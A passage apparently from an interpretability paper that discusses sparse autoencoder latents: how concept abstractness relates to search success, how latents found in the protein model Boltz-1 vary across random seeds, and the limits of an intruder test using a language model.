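In real models, a concept's abstractness is a poor predictor of whether a search will succeed. Grammatical number is quite abstract, yet single latents for it work across several languages. Qian and Scherrer found a general signal for English that is no more abstract, but no set of latents they tried could reproduce it.

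The choice of SAE may matter more. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that SAEs trained with different random seeds often learn different latents. The Boltz-1 latents that cover a large share of one amino acid usually reappeared with other seeds, but the four zinc-binding latents and the HRD-motif latent did not, with similarities of only 0.21 to 0.41. Jedryszek and Crook checked whether groups of latents in the other SAEs covered the same directions, and found no evidence that they did. Someone who searched for zinc binding in just one of these SAEs could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about Boltz-1.

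Unsupervised discovery wouldn't necessarily do better with abstract concepts. It needs a latent for the concept too, and a description that goes beyond the examples' surface similarities. The language model in the intruder test relied on the amino acids and did no better than guessing when they were uninformative, even though it was also given the protein's name and nearby annotations.
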